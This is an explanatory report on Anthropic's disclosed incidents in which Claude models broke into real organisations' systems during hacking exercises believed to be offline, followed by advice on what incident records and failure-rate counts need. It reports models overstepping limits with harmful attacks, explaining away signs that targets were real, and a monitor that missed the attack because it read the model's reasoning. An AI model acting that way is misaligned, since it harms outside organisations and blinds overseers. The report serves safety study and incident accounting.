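A company can search its own records instead of waiting for complaints. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The exercises were supposed to be simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case among transcripts its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

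Even with such thorough records, the failure rate depends on what Anthropic counts. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 2 per 100,000. But one of the three consisted of four runs that attacked the same target, so counting runs instead of incidents doubles the rate to about 4 per 100,000. Dividing the four known incidents by all 481 million transcripts gives less than 1 per 100 million, which is meaningless as a failure rate because many of those transcripts probably offered no opportunity for such an attack.

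Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement, writing that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

The clearest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the information it had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, but during the incident Mythos 5 had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic also replayed one decision with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about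 as often as before. It abandoned its original approach only when it was told unambiguously that the system was on the public internet.

The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded it was a replica. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also treated outside systems as part of the exercise.

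The models treated real systems as part of a test and behaved badly, which is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found cases outside cybersecurity exercises in which Google's Gemini, while helping an ordinary user, wrongly reasoned that it was being tested. Anthropic thinks its own models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody has told them to carry out a cyberattack.

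Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The incidents refute any claim that those checks would catch every such problem, but they can't show how many others remain. Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Those are reductions of about 60%, but they come from another offline test. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. The test cannot show whether they would stop on a real system or explain away the evidence that it was real, as Mythos 5 did.

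### What a useful incident record would contain

Existing collections differ in which incidents they include. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, and scores each for how far the agent overstepped and how much it deceived. The AI Incident Database accepts a much wider range of harms. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 109 new records in the database from February to April 2026 and 148 in the following three months. This 36% increase in new records doesn't measure growth in incidents, because the database often adds events some time after they occur.

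To help check a reported safety gain, an incident record would need at least six things:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Release | Different versions often share a product name. |
| Date of the event | Posts can appear months later, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback replaced one version with another within days. |
| Product | A model may have different tools and safeguards in a chat app, a coding agent and an API. |
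| Amount of use | The failure rate depends on how many tasks gave the system a chance to fail in this way. |
| Severity | A fall in minor cases can hide a rise in serious ones. |
| How the case was found | A new monitor or a more thorough search can raise the count by itself. |

Suppose a developer's records show 30 unauthorised deletions in 10 million tasks with an old release and 24 in 20 million with a new one. The count has fallen by a fifth, but the rate has fallen by 60%, from 3 per million to 1.2. If the cases are independent, the margin of error puts the reduction between about 32% and 77%. But suppose the developer found the old release's deletions through user complaints, which revealed half of them, and the new release's through a monitor that caught them all. The old rate would then be 6 per million, and the reduction would be 80%.

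A monitor can also miss the cases that matter. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. A developer that had used only the version that read the reasoning would probably have recorded no incident.

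Users can report what happened to them, but only the developer knows how many tasks each release handled. The observatory wants AI companies to disclose serious incidents. That would give the public more cases, but the public couldn't calculate a failure rate unless the companies also published how much each release was used.
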